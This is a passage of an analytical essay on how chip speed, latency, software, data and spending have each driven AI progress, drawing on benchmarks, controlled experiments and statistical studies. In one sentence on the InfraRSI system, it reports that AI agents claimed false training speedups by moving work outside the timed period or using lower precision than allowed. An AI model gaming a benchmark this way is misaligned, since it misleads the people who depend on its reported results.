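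Buying more network links can ease that problem, but steps that must happen in order set a harder limit. In their model, each of 100 layers needs two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. They assume each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication, however many chips share the work. One training step therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so at most about two billion steps fit in three months.

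Developers could get more out of each step with larger batches, but only up to the critical batch size, beyond which more examples barely improve the estimate of how best to adjust the parameters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume four million tokens per batch. Two billion steps would then cover nearly 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for a model of about 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Training it would take roughly 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. They round this to 10³¹ and treat it as an absolute limit under their assumptions, because extra chips cannot shorten the steps.

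The delays hardly matter today, since one matrix multiplication in a large run typically takes one to ten milliseconds. The estimated maximum run size is also very uncertain. It depends on the squares of the batch size, the length of the run and the delay, so cutting delays to a tenth would allow a run a hundred times larger, and tripling the training time to nine months would allow one nine times larger. Better links are estimated to raise the maximum by at most about two orders of magnitude. Going further would need algorithms that work with much larger batches, or models with fewer, wider layers.

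### Reinforcement learning and agents

Serial delays already matter a great deal in reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks of reinforcement learning, roughly twice the chip time of Beam's main training run.

Most of that work is generating text. Writing the attempts, called the rollout, takes 60% to 80% of training time according to *BatchGen* (2026), and over 70% in the tests in *ROSE* (2026). Some attempts are much longer than others, and in a simple system all the chips wait for the last attempt to finish before they update the model. In the *BatchGen* tests on 16 GPUs, the final eight or fewer attempts, each longer than 40,000 tokens, accounted for 30% to 80% of the rollout time. At the B200's ceiling of 114 tokens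 a second, writing 40,000 tokens takes almost six minutes. In another test, described in *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025), the GPUs spent about half their total time waiting for the slowest worker.

Adding chips reduces this waiting only a little. In the ROSE tests, more GPUs cut the rollout from 607 to 435 seconds, partly because the agents' caches had more memory to share. Reflection avoided much of the waiting by training on finished attempts while others were still running. It used 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs to generate text for every GPU that updated the model. The drawback is that some attempts come from an older version of the model than the one they are used to train.

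Agents also wait for their tools. Database searches and code tests usually run on an ordinary processor or a remote service, and the GPU may be idle in the meantime. *JigsawRL* (2026) found that this can take more than half the total time. A failed tool call adds further delay because the model must work out what went wrong and try again. *Libra* (2026) describes a training run in which the average attempt grew from about 2,500 to 11,500 tokens, until generating text took longer than updating the model.

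If tools take half of an agent's time, a chip that generated text instantly would only double the agent's speed. Agents that do AI research may wait longer for their tools, since these include training runs, such as the five-minute trials of Karpathy's agent.

### Faster software on the same chips

Better software can recover much of the lost time without new hardware. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, and a better kernel can do the same operation while moving less data. In attention, the part of a language model that compares each token with earlier ones, a simple kernel writes a large table of comparisons to memory and reads it back. FlashAttention kernels, which Reflection used for Beam, process the table in blocks that fit in the chip's fast internal memory and recalculate some results instead of storing them, so they finish sooner even though they do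 more arithmetic.

Other gains come from chance discoveries. Reflection found that the kernel for a fairly minor operation occupied so much of each chip that the communication software could not run alongside it. Replacing that kernel cut the time per step by 10%.

AI agents can now look for such improvements themselves. *InfraRSI* (2026) describes a system in which agents changed the settings and code of four training jobs on 8 or 16 GPUs. The jobs ran 1.83 times faster on average, and mean utilisation rose from 17.4% to 30.0%. The largest speedup, 2.75 times, was on a job that still reached only 17.6% utilisation, so part of the gain came from poor starting points. The language models were bad at predicting which changes would work. They predicted a 2% gain from one change that produced 55% in a trial. Some apparent gains were false because the agents had moved work outside the timed period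 or used less precise numbers than the task allowed.

Lower precision helps with both limits in the roofline model where the task allows it, because halving the bits per number halves the data to move and speeds up the arithmetic. If the 70-billion-parameter model used 4 bits per parameter, the B200's ceiling for one user would rise from 114 to 229 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis finds that leading open models lose no measurable accuracy at 4 bits and produce almost twice as many tokens per chip. Training can use 4-bit numbers too, which makes utilisation figures harder to compare. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures speed against the chip's 16-bit peak, so its utilisation figures can exceed 100%.

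Software can also raise serial speed. In speculative decoding, a small model quickly guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all together. The large model reads its parameters only once for the whole group, and arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle do the extra work, so checking five guesses takes hardly longer than writing one token. *Beat the long tail* (2025) uses this method to finish the longest attempts in reinforcement learning sooner without changing the model's output. *TAILROLL* (2026) reports that better scheduling shortened rollouts by 24% to 34% and whole training steps by about 21% in tests on competition mathematics.

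These gains add up. NVIDIA says software has cut the cost of generating text with one open model on B200-generation systems to a fifth of what it was when the systems launched.

### Which kinds of speed would help

"Faster" hardware would mean something different for each kind of work.

| Work | What mostly slows it | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Training a large conventional model | Arithmetic, then communication | Faster arithmetic, more chips |
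| Training a large mixture-of-experts model | Communication between chips | Faster links, better kernels |
| Training very small models | Fixed time to start each operation | Shorter delays, or several trials on one chip |
| Reading long prompts | Arithmetic | Faster arithmetic, more chips |
| Writing for one user | Reading parameters from memory | Memory bandwidth, shorter delays between chips |
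| Writing for many users | Reading their caches | Memory bandwidth and capacity, more chips |
| Reinforcement learning | The longest attempts | Faster writing of each attempt |
| Agents that use tools | Tools as well as writing | Faster tools, faster writing |
| Training runs approaching 10³¹ FLOP | Steps that must run in order | Shorter delays, larger useful batches |

Chip makers have improved arithmetic faster than memory, and have reduced delays least in the designs that large training runs use. A new chip's peak FLOP/s is therefore a fair guide to the speedup for the first and fourth kinds of work in the table, but usually overstates the gain for the others.

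## Experiments that test old and new methods with the same computing power

AI methods and computers have improved together, so measurements of today's systems cannot show how much each has contributed. Researchers can separate the two by running an old method on a new machine, or by comparing old and new methods with the same amount of compute. Nearly all such experiments use small models, because repeating a large training run with outdated methods would cost millions of dollars. This is a serious limitation, since some of the most valuable methods seem to help much more in large runs than in small ones.

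### A digit reader from 1989

In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from zip codes. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 tiny images over three days on a Sun workstation. In 2022, Karpathy rewrote the program and trained the network on a laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster. Training took longer on an A100, a far more powerful AI chip, because the network is so small and the program adjusts it after every image. The training method would have to change to take advantage of the chip's throughput. Karpathy expected a further speedup of about 100 times if the A100 processed all the images together.

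Speed alone did not make the network more accurate. Karpathy's version misread 82 of 2,007 test images and LeCun's misread 102, but Karpathy had to use similar images from a later collection because the originals seem to be lost. Karpathy then added modern methods one after another, with the same training images and practically the same network.

| Method, added to those above it | Passes through the training images | Test images misread |
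|---|---|---|
| The 1989 design | 23 | 82 |
| Modern output layer and measure of error | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting parameters | 23 | 72 |
| Shifting images by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout (switching off random neurons in training) and a simpler neuron function | 80 | 32 |

Together the changes removed about 60% of the errors, and the finished network classifies a digit as quickly as the old one. Training takes almost four times as long, which in 1989 would have meant nearly 12 days. Increasing the training set to 50,000 images also helped, leaving 54 errors with the 1989 design and 24 with the modernised one.

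LeCun's workstation could therefore have run much better software than anyone had in 1989, but finding that software on it would have been slow. At three days a run, one workstation can do about 120 trials a year, and the laptop can do as many in three hours. Karpathy also knew in advance which methods were likely to work. He ran out of ideas after these few changes, partly because several later inventions only help in much larger networks, and concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

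Programmers also used much faster machines to develop the chess program that hippke ran on a 1994 personal computer. The test cannot show whether they could have developed it on a 1994 machine.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, with everyone using the same hardware, eight H100 GPUs. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on a collection of web text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The contest started from a May 2024 program that trained the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 45 minutes.

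By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 86 seconds, a 31-fold speedup on the same hardware. In October, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) described cutting the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds by giving the model hints based on n-grams (short sequences of tokens). That is a larger proportional gain than all the other records since the start of 2025 combined. Most of the 2025 records that Brunborg lists cut the time by less than 3%.

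Each record also makes the next experiment quicker. In an eight-hour day, one machine can complete ten runs of 45 minutes or more than 300 runs of 86 seconds. Here, better software has raised serial speed much as a faster computer would.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the first 77 records in April with the help of an AI coding tool. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as adopting a new software library or changing a setting, accounted for a 21-fold speedup, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for the deep ones. Techniques that contributors took directly from elsewhere gave a 6.7-fold speedup, techniques they adapted gave 3.0-fold, and their own inventions gave 1.6-fold. At first, contributors were catching up with published research, and only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. That early invention was Muon,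 a new rule for adjusting parameters. It came from work on a very small model, and the developers of the very large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it.

METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% speedup took roughly 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. METR considers this estimate very uncertain. At that rate, a 33-fold speedup would take one person about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes how three Yale students tried dozens of ideas that failed before taking 0.6 seconds off the record in May 2026.

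AI agents share credit with people for four of the 77 records. METR rated none of the four as deep. Station, an agent from the company Dualverse AI, did find a bug that people had missed for months, which kept one of the program's settings from taking effect. METR does not think four records are enough to show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's, since recent human records look similar. The compute and the number of failed attempts behind the four records are also unknown, and METR (2026) warned in July that people mostly report such work when it succeeds.

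A related contest counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes only to the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) and a few settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that did about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using 14,000 hours of GPU time. The better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. By August, the human record was down to 2,600. Prime Intellect reports that in its tests that month, the best model, Fable 5, started from a baseline of 3,290 and reached 2,726 after 8.7 days. It made half of that improvement on the first day. Trial and error by machine clearly works on this task, but the later gains took far more compute than the early ones.

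Over a longer period, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, and they attribute this to better algorithms. METR cites a nearly identical figure for fixed hardware, 707-fold, from the economist Parker Whitfill, but also an estimate by Hans Gundlach that the cost fell only about 75-fold. Both analyses find that the number of FLOP needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or roughly 27 to 41 over seven years. If so, the remaining factor of about 20 in the 700-fold figure came from doing the same arithmetic faster, for example with FlashAttention or 16-bit numbers. Some of that speedup depends on hardware, because 16-bit numbers save so much time only on chips with circuits designed for them.

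The 700-fold figure may also apply only to this task. Willison quotes a 600-fold fall in the cost of matching the full GPT-2 with Karpathy's nanochat, but newer and cheaper chips contributed to that fall, so software alone must account for less. The speedrun record has fallen almost thirteenfold since March 2026, with the n-gram hints accounting for a nearly sixfold reduction, but AI software in general has surely not become thirteen times more efficient in seven months. Cunningham and his co-authors acknowledge that a fuller measure would include other abilities and improvements that depend on scale, which a contest with one small target cannot detect.

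### Old and new language models at several sizes

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked directly for improvements that depend on scale. A statistical study of published models had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, the team began with a tiny Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind nearly all current language models.

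Gundlach's team replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. They call this ratio the compute-equivalent gain. Using an older optimiser raised the compute needed by 87%, as did moving the step that keeps the numbers within a stable range to its older position. An older way of encoding word order raised it by 44%, and an older function for computing each neuron's output raised it by 17%. Changing the schedule that sets how much the model is adjusted at each training step made less than 5% difference. The team also found that papers proposing a new method usually report larger gains for it than later comparisons do.

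These gains do not multiply. From the separate tests, the researchers expected that replacing four components together would raise the compute needed 3.43-fold, but it rose only 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit. Combining the gains claimed in separate papers will therefore overstate progress.

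The second experiment compared whole designs at different sizes. Before the Transformer, the leading design for language was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The team trained LSTMs, Transformers in the style of 2017 and modern Transformers, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and adjusted the learning rate (the size of each correction) separately for each design. They then fitted a scaling law to the best results of each:

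loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and A and α are constants for each design. A larger α means the loss falls faster as compute grows. The fitted α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017 Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower than the other two. The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the changes between them help about equally at every size.

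Setting the losses of the LSTM and the modern Transformer equal shows that the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. The gain therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 whenever compute grows tenfold. This fits fairly well with figures Epoch AI quotes from the study's first version, in which the Transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

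### From small experiments to large models

Gundlach and colleagues extend the fitted curves to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the size of the largest 2023 training runs in the study's trend, and get a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and smaller changes to the Transformer account for 2.6. The remaining factor of 3.7 comes from dividing compute differently between parameters and text. Kaplan's group had recommended putting most extra compute into larger models, whereas Hoffmann's group later recommended splitting it evenly between parameters and text. At large sizes, following Kaplan's advice wastes more compute as runs get bigger. The study's abstract gives a total of 6,930, which includes gains estimated from other papers.

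These totals are much less certain than the measurements. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends their curve by five orders of magnitude. The study's first version extended it to 10²³ FLOP and estimated a gain of more than 20,000. In the revised version, changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction changes the estimated gain from 3,360 to 485 or 35,860, even when the curves must match the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers also spent years learning how to train large Transformers, while hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs. Better training settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap, although the study's two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version at every size. The direction of the effect seems credible to me only within the measured range.

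The exact size of the gain beyond that range is close to guesswork. Even so, a Transformer advantage that grows with compute would explain why so little of the progress seen in statistics on large models shows up in small experiments. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the methods the team tested, combined with other papers' estimates for better data and other changes, give a gain of about 76-fold.

Whether software has improved more than hardware may also depend on the amount of compute used. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods may have improved only about 20-fold in roughly a decade, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. At the largest scales, methods improved thousands-fold, but developers could get most of that gain only by buying more compute.

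Estimates of software progress also depend on the baseline. If a company trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more compute each time, the model's efficiency relative to LSTMs grows about 63% a year, while its efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays constant at a factor of two. A study that uses LSTMs as the baseline would therefore report rapid software progress even in years when nobody invented a new method.

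Comparisons at equal FLOP also leave out one advantage of the Transformer. During training, an LSTM has to process the tokens of a passage in order, while a Transformer can process them all at once, so an accelerator completes the same number of FLOP sooner for a Transformer than for an LSTM. That advantage would disappear on a computer with high serial speed and little parallel capacity.

### Better data

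Gundlach's team did not test the effect of training data, which may have contributed more than any change to the models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy sets of questions, because loss is not comparable between different texts. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

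Multiplied together, these factors would give a 44-fold improvement, but Patel and Han report a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. The benchmark scores are noisy, and the result depends on which recipe and collection represent each year. Small models may also benefit more from careful filtering, since poor text uses up some of their limited capacity.

Finding better data still takes compute. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, noted that automated researchers could make many of these improvements by training models on different data and comparing the results. More compute for experiments would allow more of these comparisons.

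### How hardware affects which ideas look good

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested compute-independent and scale-dependent methods (which they call "compute-dependent") on nanoGPT models of two sizes. The compute-independent methods gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and roughly matched the baseline in the larger one. These results fit the theory, but the experiment did not reach the scale at which the theory predicts large gains.

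Sanderson's team relies on published results for those gains, which are harder to interpret. For example, it credits mixture-of-experts models with a sevenfold gain, while Gundlach's team reads the literature as showing a twofold gain or less.

If the best methods are compute-dependent, a researcher with a small computer may reject them after a fair test. Gundlach's fitted curves for the LSTM and the Transformer cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, near the bottom of the range the team measured, so the Transformer would look no better below that point. LeCun's network needed about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to train, which means the Sun workstation averaged about 250,000 FLOP/s. At that speed, 10¹³ FLOP takes more than a year, and 10¹⁵, where the Transformer was clearly ahead, takes over a century. Even with the Transformer's code, LeCun's group could not have discovered on that machine that it was the better design.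 In a small test of this kind in Karpathy's rerun, an image-reading Transformer about the same size as the 1989 network could not match it.

The same can happen with data. Patel and Han found that the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did much worse in their tests than an older and far smaller collection of web pages. They expect the Pile to do better than the smaller collection in larger runs, where the smaller one would run out of new text.

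Gundlach and colleagues infer that a shortage of compute would slow both the discovery and the use of new methods, and that large developers gain more from new methods than small ones do. Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but cautions against relying on it too heavily. It notes that AI capabilities improved over the year before its essay without much growth in training compute, and that this improvement is easier to explain by better data.

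Researchers can also identify a compute-dependent method without a full-size run by fitting scaling laws to small runs. Gundlach's final experiments took three days on eight V100s, chips from 2017. That is far more computing power than the Sun workstation had, but most university laboratories could obtain it today. Small runs are less useful for judging methods that mainly prevent failures in large runs. Those failures seldom occur in small runs, so the methods can look useless. Patel and Han argue that much of the research on model design has been on such methods, which keep training stable and within memory limits as models grow.

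## Statistical studies: how much past progress came from hardware

Controlled experiments are too small to cover the models that companies released, so researchers also use historical records to estimate how much compute and software each contributed to progress. Most of these studies attribute about half of past progress or more to compute, and much of the rest to better software. But they take the software's existence as given, so they don't show whether anyone could have found it on slower machines.

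### How researchers split the credit

Researchers collect published models with known release dates. They estimate each model's training compute, either from its size and the amount of training data or from the number of chips and the hours they ran. They also record each model's score on a common test, then fit a curve that relates the score to both compute and date. The effect of the date, after allowing for compute, is their estimate of software progress, which many call algorithmic progress.

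In its simplest form, the curve is

capability = constant + a × ln(compute) + b × year.

Here a measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures how much a year of better software helps. Doubling compute adds a × ln 2, so software takes (a/b) × ln 2 years to match that. If a and b are equal, that is 0.69 years, or just over eight months.

Anyone who uses this formula assumes that a software improvement is worth the same factor at every scale, and that all laboratories have equally good software in any given year. The records also have to include some models with old software and a lot of compute, or new software and little compute. If every new model had more compute and better software than the last, fitting a curve could not separate the effects of the two.

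### From chess to weather forecasts

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected records from fields that included chess, Go, factoring large numbers and machine learning. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware. Most improvements were small and added up fairly smoothly. In contests between programs that search for values that make a long logical formula true, performance rose 5% to 15% a year, according to the extracts in AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress*.

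Where old programs still run, researchers can check such splits directly. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) summarises several of these tests. Koch and colleagues ran old and new programs for planning problems on old and new computers. Over about twenty years, the hardware became 20 times faster, and the algorithms became 9 times faster on one class of problem and 50 times faster on another. For chess, Adamczewski found that hardware had contributed about twice as much as software.

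*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) attributes a larger share of past progress to compute in most of the fields it covers.

| Field | Records | Effect of ten times more compute | Variation that compute explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | Error smaller by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73% to 94% |
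| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | Drilling success up 43 percentage points | 85%, after removing the trend over time |

The percentages in the last column attribute to compute some of the progress that came from better algorithms, because algorithms and computers improved over the same years. Almost anything else that grew steadily over those decades would have matched the trend too. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields have tested the effect of compute directly. The US weather agency, for example, runs a forecast for longer than it normally could to see whether the result improves. Such tests show that compute helps, but the percentages in the table still come from the correlation.

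Chess programs gained 37.6 rating points a year while their computing power grew 38% a year. At 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, hardware accounts for about 34 of those points, or 90%. The Deep Blue team expected only 200 points for each tenfold increase, which would lower hardware's contribution to 28 points, or 74%. Together with Adamczewski's result, this rough calculation puts hardware's share of progress in chess somewhere between two-thirds and nine-tenths. The share is lower in Go, where a new search method brought a large improvement in 2006.

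In all five fields, steady gains needed exponential growth in compute. The weather agency's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017, and the error in its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. If computers stopped getting cheaper, the agency would have to multiply its budget to keep improving its forecasts at that rate.

### Image recognition

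AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, made deep learning popular by its success at recognising images. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute later networks needed to match it had fallen 44-fold by 2020, halving about every 16 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu point out that how much progress is credited to hardware or software depends heavily on the performance target. An old method can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, so better software seems to matter little. But the same method may be unable to reach a hard target with any realistic amount of compute, in which case software seems to explain everything. In their fitted model, the compute needed for 60% accuracy halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halves every three weeks.

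To avoid choosing a target, they fitted a curve to the results of over a hundred networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their curve is more complicated than the formula above because either compute or data can limit a network's accuracy. For compute, they estimated a at 0.154 and b at 0.159, which gives a doubling time of about eight months. Repeating the fit on random resamples of the results gave an average of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. The slow end of that range is about the pace of Moore's law.

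Dividing the credit for the final accuracy is harder, because the contributions depend on one another. Suppose more compute alone would raise accuracy by 10 points, better software alone by 6, and both together by 20. Compute then contributes 10 points if it is added first and 14 if it is added second. Erdil and Besiroglu average each factor's contribution over all possible orders, which gives its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. In this example, compute gets 12 points and software gets 8.

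Epoch AI's summary of the study attributes about 45% of the progress to compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. Algorithms mattered more in the early years. They account for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, which needed no extra training data, but only 34% of the improvement from ResNet-50 to the much larger ViT-e.

### Language models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the method to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They compared the models' loss on Wikipedia articles and on an older standard collection of text, and tried around 90 versions of the curve. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

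Extended over 2014 to 2023, their results imply that software became about 22,000 times more efficient, a figure that Gundlach's team later tried to explain by experiment. Training compute grew about a millionfold in the same period. Effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22 billionfold. Training compute contributed a little under 60% of that growth on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally. Measured by Shapley values, compute's share is even larger, between 60% and 95% of the improvement in the models' predictions.

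Ho and colleagues warn that no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. Compute and software also tended to rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The curve also does not show whether gains came from better algorithms or better training text.

The experiments attribute far more of the software gains to the Transformer than the statistical estimate does. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed about sevenfold, roughly a fifth of all software progress on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gains they measured to the move from LSTMs to Transformers, when they extrapolate to the size of the largest 2023 models. Much of this disagreement comes from the curve used in the statistical estimate, which lowers a Transformer's loss by the same percentage at every size and so captures little of an advantage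 that grows with compute. If Gundlach's extrapolation is roughly right, software improved in a few large jumps separated by long periods of minor refinement, and the eight-month halving time is an average over both.

### Epoch AI's current estimate

In a 2026 review of this research, Epoch AI's best guess is that software progress reduces the training compute needed for a given capability tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. This includes post-training, which means the reinforcement learning and other training that follows a model's main training run. Ho's 2024 estimate works out to about threefold a year, and central estimates from later studies of newer models range from threefold to twentyfold.

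Public data are scarce because companies often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Estimating progress from only two models can therefore give an absurd result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If training efficiency rose fivefold every month, it would rise 244-million-fold in a year.

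Differences between laboratories can distort the results in larger samples too. If a laboratory with good software releases a small model late in the period, the curve will show its advantage as progress over time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimates in either direction, and that growth might be as much as nine times slower than one of Epoch AI's studies found. Companies also tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

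Epoch AI still thinks a gain of several times a year is likely, because different methods and individual cases support it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, which implies a gain of two to five times a year.

The review attributes most of the gain to better data, but it has no measured percentage. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Over that time, developers went from training on barely filtered web pages to training on carefully selected text, much of it written by other models. In Patel and Han's experiments, newer data helped small models more than newer recipes did, which also suggests that data played a large role.

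Some of these data gains depend on compute that the studies leave out. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier language model, BERT, with about 3% of its training compute, but developers had to train BERT first. If a study counts only the small model's compute, it credits software with gains that came from the large model's compute.

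### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

Epoch AI found that since 2018 the number of chips in the largest training runs has grown 1.69-fold a year, the length of the runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips therefore account for about 27% of the growth in training compute, the share that Grunewald and Phenicie cite. The three rates multiply to 3.6-fold a year, less than the 4.2-fold growth in the models' recorded compute, because many records lack one of the three numbers. For models with all three, the product grew 4.3-fold a year.

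Spending figures lead to a similar conclusion. According to Epoch AI, training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. Compute per dollar has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year, which accounts for a little over a fifth of the total growth. Higher spending accounts for the rest.

These rates can be used to estimate how much of the growth in effective compute came directly from faster chips. If software improves tenfold a year and training compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows 50-fold, and the 1.41-fold gain in chip speed is about 9% of that on a logarithmic scale. The share is 15% at the low end of Epoch AI's range for software progress and 6% at the high end. These figures probably understate the effect of better chips, since companies would have had less reason to spend so much if each dollar had bought no more computing than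 in 2018.

Heavy spending has also kept training compute growing for longer than some analysts expected. CSET calculated that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times more compute than the 2012 model that made deep learning popular, a 5.3-fold increase each year. It predicted a slowdown because of the cost, the limited supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors, but growth since 2020 has been almost as fast as before.

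### Whether faster machines led to the better software

Studies that divide progress between hardware and software count hardware's role in running finished methods. They leave out its role in helping researchers discover those methods, which may be the larger effect. Researchers find most improvements by trial and error, so with slower machines they would have tried fewer ideas. They might also have spent their time on shortcuts for small computers that nobody needs now, and dismissed methods that look unimpressive in small tests. By this argument, hardware deserves part of the credit that the studies give to software. A 50% share for software therefore doesn't imply that AI would have advanced at half the speed if chips had stopped improving in 2012.

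The argument is clearly right about the direction of the error. The size of the error depends on how much compute people needed to find the important methods, and the evidence on that is mixed.

The Transformer is the best test of the argument, since it may account for most of the software gains in language models. LeCun's 1989 workstation would have needed over a century to show the Transformer's advantage clearly, so the argument holds for computers of that time. It is much weaker for 2012. In Gundlach's experiments, a Transformer was already about six times more efficient than an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A laboratory in 2012 could have run hundreds of these small comparisons with the compute used to train AlexNet. It would still have had to think of the Transformer, probably after many failures, and a sixfold gain would have attracted less interest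 than the much larger gain seen in big models.

Newer methods depend more on large machines. Epoch AI thinks that training on human feedback and training models to reason would have been a waste of time with models as small as GPT-2, even though some of the ideas are older. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements look good in small models but fail in large ones, so a laboratory needs large trials to know which ones to keep.

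Another test is whether software improved faster once laboratories began to use much more compute, around 2018, as it should have if compute speeds up the discovery of software. Ho and colleagues checked for a change of pace at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after each date, but the difference was large only for 2017, and the data are too sparse to confirm or rule out a moderate speedup.

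In other fields of computing, algorithms and hardware have often improved by similar amounts, as one would expect if better hardware helps people find better algorithms. But Sherry and Thompson, whose survey Erdil and Besiroglu cite, found that about half of all families of algorithms had improved little or not at all. Researchers in those areas had the same faster computers as everyone else, so faster hardware was evidently not enough to produce better algorithms, though some of the existing ones may already have been close to the best possible.

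Hardware's share of past progress is probably larger than the usual estimates, but there is no good evidence that most software advances would never have appeared without faster chips. Part of the difference is due to spending, since a laboratory can run more experiments by buying more chips of the same kind.

### The Bitter Lesson and a reply

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case that growing compute decides which ideas succeed. He argued that methods that use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge throughout the history of AI. Researchers usually plan as if their computing power were fixed, so adding their own knowledge of chess or speech is one of the few ways they can improve their results. Over a period slightly longer than a typical project, computers become much cheaper, and a general method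 overtakes the specialised one. Sutton's examples are search in chess and Go, statistical methods in speech recognition, and learning in image recognition.

About a week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that AI still relied on human ingenuity, only in different parts of the work. The image-recognition networks of the time were convolutional, meaning that their designers had built in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. People also had to design each network and prepare its training data. Brooks added that Moore's law was slowing and that power consumption would make ever larger computations impractical.

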